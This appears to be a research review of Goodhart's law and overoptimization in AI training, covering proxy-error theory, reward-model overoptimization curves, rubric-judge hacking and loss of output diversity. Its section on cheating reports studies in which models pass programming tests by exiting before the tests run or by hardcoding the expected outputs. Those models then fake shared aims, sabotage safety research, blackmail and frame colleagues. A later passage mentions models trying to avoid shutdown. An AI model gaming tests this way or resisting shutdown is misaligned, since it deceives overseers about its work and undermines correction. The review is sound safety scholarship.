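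Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimization settles on a final state, every feature omitted from the objective is at its lowest possible level. Suppose the objective rewards feature $a$ but omits feature $b$. An optimizer with some $b$ left could trade it for a little more $a$ and raise its score. Here $b$ is slack because the objective does not reward it, but losing it does harm even without a disturbance.

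A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The budget example doesn't meet the second condition, because $b$ can't fall below zero and the true value stops falling at 3.16. If the true value were $\log a + \log b$, it would fall without limit as $b$ approached zero. The theorem applies to any algorithm that eventually gets as close as possible to the highest proxy score, but not to one that stops before then.

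Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a service that recommends content. The designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, the levels add up to 16, while the best possible total is 20, with every level at 5. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement can pass through that best state, but it ends with those two at about 7.1, the other two at zero and a total of 14.1.

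One possible repair in this model is to require the AI to leave omitted features unchanged, so that every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. At (2, 8), this rule would also block the useful move to (5, 5), because the budget leaves no other way to increase $a$. Another is to keep revising the proxy so that it rewards whichever features currently add the most value per extra unit. At (2, 8), an extra unit of $a$ adds about twice as much value as an extra unit of $b$, so rewarding $a$ is right until the split is even. Revising the proxy works only if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often people check, and does not interfere with the revisions.

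A proxy can also be imperfect without omitting anything, as Neth pointed out in a 2026 review of this model. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) therefore studied proxies that reward every valued feature but trade them off at the wrong rates. Fully optimizing such a proxy at least ends at a point where no feature can increase without another decreasing. But each of these points, including the one people like least, is the result of fully optimizing some such proxy.

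In the budget example, maximizing the proxy $3\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ leads to (9, 1), which is slightly worse than the starting point. The proxy $1.01a + b$ weights $a$ and $b$ much more evenly, but maximizing it leads to (10, 0). This proxy does not reflect that $b$ becomes more valuable as it runs out, so a 1% difference in weights is enough to reduce $b$ to zero.

### How rare errors decide the outcome

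When a proxy measures the right thing with some error, the outcome of optimizing it depends heavily on how often the error is very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. Like the fire sizes in the forest models, the error can be heavy-tailed, which here means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

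Suppose a developer scores many answers from a language model and keeps only the best-scoring ones. Their true quality $V$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is independent of quality and has a variance of 3. The table compares normal errors with errors from a $t$-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, and shows the average true quality of the answers kept:

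| Answers kept | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Top 10% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| Top 0.01% | 1.98 | 0.14 |

With normal errors, an answer's expected quality is always a quarter of its score, so stricter selection keeps raising expected quality. With heavy-tailed errors, an extremely high score is almost always due to an extremely large error. Mild selection works slightly better than with normal errors, but strict selection loses most of the benefit. The correlation between score and quality is 0.5 in both columns, so a designer who measured only the correlation could not foresee this loss.

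Kwa and colleagues proved the general version. As selection becomes ever stricter, average quality returns to that of unselected answers if the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and $V$ has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. Both results require the error to be independent of quality, and the heavy-tailed result needs a slightly stronger condition than the definition above.

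El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule for errors with very heavy tails. If the correlation between proxy and goal is $\rho$, a designer should keep at least a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the candidates. This fraction is about half when the correlation is 0.9 and 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict for the heavy-tailed column in the table. It would forbid any selection there, even though keeping the top 10% is clearly better than keeping half.

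Errors that are independent of true value also limit the damage. Good answers are then more likely than bad ones to pass any threshold, so selection can't make average quality worse than choosing at random. Optimization can leave people worse off than before only if the errors are related to true value, as in the budget example, where the proxy is most misleading when $b$ is gone.

Light tails then don't protect quality, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. Quality follows a normal distribution, and scores are exact except for ordinary answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, whose errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Very high scores come almost entirely from these ordinary answers, so even the strictest selection only brings quality close to 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection still favours the best of the ordinary answers. If the large errors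 instead affected answers with quality between −2 and −1, the same selection would bring quality close to −1, well below average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also dropped the independence assumption. If the goal $G$ and the error are jointly normal with mean zero, then for a high threshold $m$ on the proxy $M$,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G, M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\, m,$$

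so harder selection keeps raising the goal as long as the proxy and the goal are positively correlated. In a second example, large heavy-tailed errors tend to occur when the goal is low, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Knowing the tail is therefore not enough to predict the outcome without also knowing how the errors relate to the goal.

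Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model on a learned reward often penalize *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the probabilities of its outputs have moved from those of the original model. Suppose the original model's chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. If training raised the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, the average reward would rise by about 15, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.15. A one-in-100,000 chance of a reward above a million would give the same increase with a divergence of about 0.0003. The model's other outputs would barely change, so true quality would hardly change unless it is heavy-tailed too. This result doesn't require independence. It proves that such models exist, but not that training finds them.

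Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also searched for text that the larger model would score highly. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. A more powerful search might find something worse. Light-tailed, independent errors should prevent overoptimization, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured it in trained reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors were not independent.

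### A path with walls

Choosing among finished answers is a simple form of optimization, while reinforcement learning changes a policy step by step. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy as a list of numbers $\eta$, which records how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. The policy's expected reward is $\eta \cdot R$, where $R$ lists the reward for each action in each situation. Every policy is therefore a point in a solid with flat sides, and every reward function is a direction in which to move.

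In a simple example, a person walks across a field with walls. The proxy rewards walking north, but the true reward increases fastest 30 degrees east of north. In the open, walking north improves both. Then the walker reaches a wall and has to follow it 70 degrees west of north. The proxy still increases, at $\cos 70° = 0.34$ of its full rate, but the true reward falls, changing at $\cos 100° = -0.17$ of its full rate. Each new wall turns the path further from north, so the true reward is more likely to fall the longer the walk continues.

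This also explains when to stop. If the path runs at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction, and the true reward's direction is at most $\theta$ away from the proxy's, the true reward can fall only if $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert,$$

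where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\lVert R \rVert$ is the fastest rate at which it can increase with distance. For $\theta = 30°$, training stops once the proxy is improving at less than half its maximum rate.

Karwowski and colleagues proved that this policy has the best worst-case true reward of any on the path, across all reward functions within the angle $\theta$. The proof assumes that the rate of improvement keeps falling along the path. If it doesn't, the rule may stop too early, but it still prevents a decline. If the designer has underestimated $\theta$, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

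The experiments used small simulated worlds, such as grids up to 14 squares wide, and proxies made by mixing the true reward with a second, random one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as the proxy was optimized harder. That makes the decline common, but in most experiments fully optimizing the proxy did not cause it. The percentage depends on the worlds and proxies used, so it is not an estimate for deployed AI.

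The stopping rule prevented every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it guards against every direction the true reward could have within $\theta$. If the true reward in the walled field lay 30 degrees *west* of north, following the wall would increase it at 0.77 of its full rate, and stopping would be a mistake. For large systems, designers would also have to estimate $\eta$ and $\theta$, which can be expensive and imprecise.

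### Errors that a test can miss

Designers might try to limit the error by testing the AI before they deploy it. Cross and colleagues model such a test, which an AI passes if its values agree with human values in nearly all states of the world. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it without limit brings the true value to its minimum, whatever the method.

If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows one wrong state. In the paper's railway example, an AI controls two switches, which gives four possible states. The proxy agrees with people about three of them but gives its highest score to the fourth, where two trains collide. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, so one wrong state is less than a millionth of the total. If people consider some states perfect, the test can be less strict, because a catastrophic proxy then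 has to misjudge all of those and at least one more. When the world varies continuously, a catastrophic proxy can always pass, however strict the test, because its score can have an extremely narrow spike at the worst state.

The $2\varepsilon$ limit from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't apply here, because a test that only limits how often the score is wrong still allows large errors in a few places.

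A spike in the proxy can also make the outcome worsen suddenly as optimization gets stronger. Suppose a million states have true values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and the proxy scores them correctly. One further state is worth 0, but the proxy gives it 1. Cross and colleagues describe an optimizer that makes each state's probability proportional to $e^{k \times \text{score}}$, where a larger $k$ means stronger optimization. Under this optimizer, the average true value rises from 0.45 at $k = 0$ to 0.87 at $k = 50$, then falls to 0.44 at $k = 94$ and almost to zero at $k = 150$. A test of 10,000 random states would miss the bad one 99% of the time. With a billion ordinary states, the average would still be 0.89 at $k = 94$ and would not fall to half that until about $k = 158$.

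These theorems concern whether catastrophic proxies exist, not how often training produces them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike in their proof is not a natural function, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that catastrophe is the usual result when a sufficiently capable AI pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. In their model, random behaviour is harmless, and the danger comes from competence. For example, an AI rewarded for reducing outages on a power grid might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. They prove a lower bound on the information about human preferences that a safe objective must contain:

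$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{D}{p}.$$

Here $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, of a capable agent bringing about any one chosen outcome. $D$ measures how far the required performance exceeds that of an AI optimizing an arbitrary objective.

The bound may be huge or modest, depending on numbers nobody knows. Rewards in the model run from −1 to 1. If an arbitrary objective scores about 0.01, the safety threshold is 0.5 and $p$ is one in a million, the bound is about 0.3 megabytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real requirement could be millions or billions of terabytes. Their theorems also assume that learning the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the rest, which describes human preferences poorly. They prove that, under a mild condition, optimizing some simple proxy by some limited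 amount does better than the uninformed starting point, but the proof does not show how to find that amount.

### Does an unknown breaking point justify a limit?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from this theory that developers need a principled limit on how strongly they optimize general-purpose AI. Their argument has five premises:

1. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective.
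2. The objective never fully captures what the developers want.
3. Under strong optimization, these gaps plausibly make further optimization harmful.
4. Nobody can locate in advance the point at which this begins.
5. AI agents beyond that point will resist correction, so the harm may be irreversible.

Training falls short of its objective because models have limited capacity, data are finite and developers stop training early. But a small shortfall can be harmless, and stopping early on a flawed objective is one of the remedies Maier and colleagues recommend. Their argument about the objective itself is stronger, because people's preferences are vague, inconsistent and dependent on context, and nobody has managed to write them as a formula.

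The step from an imperfect objective to a harmful one is weaker. Maier and colleagues call harm a plausible default because avoiding it requires the objective's errors to have thinner tails than the true goal, which they think is unlikely for complex human preferences. The theorems they rely on cover a few families of distributions and describe what happens as optimization increases without limit. Uncertainty about the tails is also not evidence that they are heavy. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, and most of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues showed no decline. But light tails don't guarantee safety when errors depend on the true value, so the theory doesn't establish either harm or safety as the default.

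Developers can sometimes avoid having to locate the breaking point in advance by having people judge the model's work at intervals and stopping optimization when its true quality begins to fall. This would work in the budget example, where the decline is gradual at first. It would be far less reliable in the spike example, where the true value is still near its peak shortly before it collapses. It would also fail if the first bad outcome were irreversible.

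The best reply to Maier and colleagues is that an unknown breaking point doesn't help developers decide where to limit optimization. If the breaking point could be anywhere, it could be below the level of optimization they already use. A limit can also do harm. In the study by Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping lost up to 44% of the reward. In the Air France study, where the objective included delays, the stronger optimizer built in more slack than the weaker one.

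Still, developers can choose a limit without knowing the breaking point, by comparing gains and risks. Suppose another round of training is worth 1 and has a 0.1% chance of passing the breaking point. If passing it would do harm worth 100, the expected loss is 0.1, and the round is worthwhile. If the harm would be 10,000, the expected loss is 10, and the round is not worthwhile. To limit optimization, developers could train less or use a smaller model, as Maier and colleagues suggest. Cross and colleagues favour a quantilizer, which chooses at random among high-scoring options instead of taking the best.

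The case for a limit therefore depends more on how severe and lasting the harm beyond the breaking point would be than on whether anyone can locate that point. To argue that the harm would be severe and lasting, Maier and colleagues rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and gain resources. They cite controlled experiments in which models tried to avoid shutdown, but also critics who dispute that the tendency is inevitable. None of the theorems about proxies and errors resolves that dispute.

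## Experiments that increase training pressure on language models

The theorems about imperfect objectives show what optimization can do to a model, but not how often it happens in training. To find out, researchers train a model harder and harder against one fixed reward and keep measuring the quality they actually want. This is expensive because plotting a single curve of these measurements can require thousands of human judgments.

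### The curves from 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by replacing people with a large *reward model*, a language model that gives each answer a score, and treating its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer in each pair it had scored higher. They then optimized a language model to score well on one of these smaller models, the proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

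The experiments used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured optimization strength by the KL divergence between the optimized model's outputs and the original's. For best-of-n, this is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives 5.9 and choosing from 60,000 gives 10. In reinforcement learning, it grows as training continues.

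With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

A larger $\alpha$ means a faster early gain, and a larger $\beta$ means the gain turns into a loss sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

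The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope is zero, at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the gold score peaks at 0.90, at a KL divergence of about 20. It falls to 0.39 at a divergence of 100 and to zero at 148, where training has undone all the improvement. Stopping at a divergence of 5 would give 0.76, or 85% of the peak. As in the forest model, stopping well short of the peak loses little compared with what overshooting can lose.

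A better proxy raises the peak and moves it to a much larger divergence. If $\beta$ falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the peak moves from a divergence of 20 to 106 and rises from 0.90 to 1.55. In the experiments, larger reward models had lower values of $\beta$, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly changed. More training data for the proxy also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

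A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher score, but the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner.

These experiments show the effect of a flawed proxy, not the loss of a margin against disturbances. The type of question stayed the same throughout, so quality fell under normal conditions, and anyone who could see the gold score would have noticed. The curves also leave out one source of error, because a real developer's "gold" standard is human labels, which can differ from what people want.

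Later work supports the rise and fall but suggests that KL divergence is a poor gauge of overoptimization. Gao and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for a similar result. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training runs on three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. When trained with a method that rewards varied output, all three reached similar divergences, but only the middle size showed severe overoptimization at that level, so a divergence that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

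Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its peak.

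### Rubrics and cheap judges

Many current training tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single correct answer. Developers often write a *rubric* for each question, a list of weighted criteria. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. Because the judge has to grade every answer in training, developers have a reason to choose one that is inexpensive to run.

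Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics. Every 20 training steps, they tested the models on questions from a different collection and graded the answers twice, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. The table shows the stronger judge's scores, in percent:

| Model size | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
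|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

In the largest medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The pattern from 2022 therefore persists with a newer training algorithm and a different kind of reward. Each peak is the best of many checkpoints, so luck inflates it slightly, but not enough to explain a 17-point drop.

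A harsher judge would lower the whole curve, but harshness alone would not bend it downward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the model changes, which could bend the curve, but the model's answers suggest a real decline. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

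The decline in the previous experiment could be fragility to unfamiliar questions, since the test questions differed from the training questions. But performance can also decline on questions similar to those used in training. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and tested it on held-out questions. Three judges stronger than the one used in training found that the model's answers met fewer of the grading rubrics' requirements as its training reward rose. The training judge had been giving credit for content that the answers left out.

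Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the training settings the same and changed the judge. On medical questions, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of criteria, and the strong judge on 92%. Mahmoud and colleagues then tracked the share of the training judge's newly awarded credits that all three panel models rejected. As training went on, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

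On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. A better proxy therefore prevented the decline with the same amount of training, which supports the rival hypothesis that the objective causes the problem.

Training with the better judge did not solve the whole problem, however. Strong judges preferred the resulting model to the original when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they rated the answers without one. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Even a perfect judge would not fix this, because the rubrics left out those three qualities. Content diversity declined for the same reason in the recommendation example from the theory of omitted features.

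Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak judge, and the share of wrongly credited criteria rose by about as much as in the 7-billion-parameter model. In Yang and colleagues' study, science scores fell by 16 to 22 points, with no clear trend by model size. So in three studies, larger models did not exploit a fixed proxy noticeably more than smaller ones. But none of these models was large by current standards, and Gao and colleagues warned that a more capable model might manipulate its proxy deliberately, in which case their curves could stop holding.

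*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the damage from an imperfect judge depends on its accuracy among the best answers, not its average error, because training concentrates the model's output on those answers. Some researchers have reported that training tolerates judges with double-digit error rates, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) finds that whether this holds depends on how finely the reward distinguishes between answers and on the training algorithm.

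### How training makes answers more alike

Increasing optimization strength also tends to reduce variety. Researchers measure variety with *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it concentrates on a few:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

If two words each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is 0.33.

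Training can narrow the range of methods a model uses even when those methods earn the same reward. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 50% of its attempts and by method B in 20%. Both methods always give the correct answer, and the remaining 30% of attempts are wrong. Basic reinforcement learning strengthens each option in proportion to how often the model tries it and how far its reward exceeds the average. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.7, so the push toward A is $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ and the push toward B is $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. A's share grows faster because the model tries it more often. By the time wrong attempts have fallen to 1%, the model uses A in about 90% of attempts and B in about 9%, and the entropy has fallen from 1.03 to 0.36.

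Method B is a form of slack. Training would make the model less likely to try B on a similar problem where method A did not work. According to *PEAR* (2025), Cui and colleagues (2025) identified the same cause in language models, showing that entropy falls systematically when training reinforces answers that are both likely and better than average.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on questions like those in training than on unfamiliar ones. Models whose entropy fell further were also worse *calibrated*, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy. One sign that a model is unsure is that it gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Users would lose this warning if the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Managers who smooth out an ecosystem's fluctuations may lose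 warning signs in a similar way.

There is also some evidence that variety helps models reason. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy where models checked or corrected their own work, and where they produced rare solutions. This is a correlation, and hard problems may cause the variety without the variety helping to solve them.

Yang and colleagues also trained models with part of each rubric randomly omitted from the reward at each step. On science questions, these models had an entropy of 0.35 late in training, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary models, and their scores declined less. But the omissions also made the proxy harder to exploit, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of a better reward either.

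### One attempt or 256

A more direct test of lost options is to let a model try a problem many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k .$$

Suppose a model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 1%. Its average pass@1 is 5.5% and its average pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%. Someone who can check hundreds of answers would then be better off with the original model, even though the trained one is much better at giving a single answer.

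Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this in models that learn from problems with checkable answers. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on 821 similar problems and on MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems. The scores are percentages:

| Training steps | Similar problems, pass@1 | Similar problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
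|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the benefit came in the first 150 steps. Later training brought most of the loss and mainly improved the model's results on problems it had already practised. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on these training problems but by only 3 on similar new ones, while pass@256 fell by more than 4.

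Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in other models and in programming and visual tasks. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another pair, the base model solved 23 of 30 contest problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to 25 difficult school problems and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success.

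Lower entropy accounts for only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output random enough to match the base model's entropy, it improved slightly but still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. Making individual word choices more random evidently does not bring back solution methods that training has made unlikely.

They conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. Their data include exceptions. In one range of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had not. When they compared six training algorithms on the 821 similar problems, three scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts. The narrowing is small and appears only in the longer run.

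ProRL (2025) reported the opposite outcome, that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. These claims are compatible with Yue and colleagues' measurements, which come from particular models and training runs, but they contradict the idea that the base model sets a general limit. Yue and colleagues left open whether larger-scale training would surpass that limit, and found that a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions could solve more problems than its base.

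Part of the dispute depends on what counts as a new ability. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 23% chance of solving it in 256 attempts, so it will usually appear unable to. If training raises its success rate to 50%, one researcher could call that a new ability and another more efficient sampling. The distinction hardly matters to someone who has time for only one attempt.

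Yue and colleagues' results are clearer evidence of narrower output than of fragility. On MATH500, their test of unfamiliar problems, the single-attempt success rate rose throughout training. The case for fragility is stronger if the change is in how people use the model. A programmer who can run hundreds of candidate programs against tests depends on pass@k, which training did not reward. For that programmer, the rare solutions were useful slack, and losing them reduces performance.

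### What a model learns from cheating

A model rewarded for passing tests in a programming task may find a way to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model that learns to do this also behaves worse in other situations.

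*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues told models about ways to cheat, either in the instructions or through invented documents added to the training data. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those ways of cheating were possible. In unrelated tests, models that learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

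MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the effect by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to act like a dishonest assistant, while cheating with permission does not.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model of 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code. They then tested the model for misconduct such as blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. They combined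 these results with ratings from an automated auditor into a misalignment score between 0 and 1.

In the five runs with ordinary instructions, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Misbehaviour increased as cheating took hold. Each run lasted only 24 steps, so the misbehaviour did not come from large amounts of training. Once nearly every attempt cheats successfully, nearly all attempts earn the same reward, so further training changes little.

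Here a flawed proxy caused fragility that stayed hidden until the task changed. By the end of training, cheating was nearly universal whether or not it was permitted, so the reward didn't indicate which models would misbehave on other tasks.

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model before training, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as acceptable. When they checked the model before training, it spoke well of cheating, even under challenge, so the protection seemed to have worked. But after learning to cheat, the model scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than the unprotected models.

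Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got weaker and less consistent results with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to cheat when the instructions described how. In this setting, the highest overall rate of misbehaviour for any model was 6.4%, although that model framed a colleague in 27% of trials. The largest model misbehaved hardly more than a version trained on the same tasks without the loopholes. After training on invented documents, one small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials. Changing the instructions had no clear benefit, and models given inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misbehaviour on two tests.

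The two replications used different models, tasks and grading. Golechha and colleagues counted only clear cases of malicious or self-interested conduct, while Jose and Stastny also included broader ratings of concerning behaviour. Golechha and colleagues also tested inoculation on only one small model, with a penalty that kept it close to its original behaviour. Cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour in some models, but these results don't establish how common that is or how reliably new instructions prevent it.

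## Experiments that disturb highly trained models

A model can score well on a sound objective and still fail when somebody changes its weights or inputs. Researchers look for this fragility by disturbing a trained model and measuring how much performance it loses. Many experiments on weights apply the same disturbance to models with different amounts of training to test whether harder training caused the fragility. Most experiments on inputs only attack a finished system, which can show that a strong system is fragile but not that optimization made it fragile.

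### Longer pretraining

Developers usually build a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. *Fine-tuning* then trains it on a much smaller set of examples for a particular job, such as following instructions. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can damage what the model learned earlier, much as small changes to the coefficients of some optimized controllers made them unstable.

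In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining always scored better. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and 2% worse on science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", which is a strong name for a loss of 2 or 3%, but the base model's score did not reveal the loss.

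The copies all came from one training run, in which the developers had gradually changed other settings too. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise degraded it. With enough training, this damage grew faster than the base model improved, so the disturbed model got worse.

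They explain this with a simplified network that learns patterns one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength $s$ reduces the error by $s^2$, but noise in the weights now distorts that pattern too, which adds an error of $c\,s$, where $c$ depends on the amount of noise. Learning the pattern is worthwhile only if $s$ is greater than $c$. Suppose there are four patterns, with strengths 5, 3, 1 and 0.5, and $c = 2$. Leaving out a constant that is the same in every row, the errors are:

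| Patterns learned | Error, weights intact | Error, weights disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.25 | 35.25 |
| 1 | 10.25 | 20.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 17.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 18.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 19.00 |

Learning the last two patterns hardly improves the nominal score, and it makes the network perform worse when disturbed. With less noise, those patterns would be worth learning, so the best amount of training depends on how large a disturbance the developer expects.

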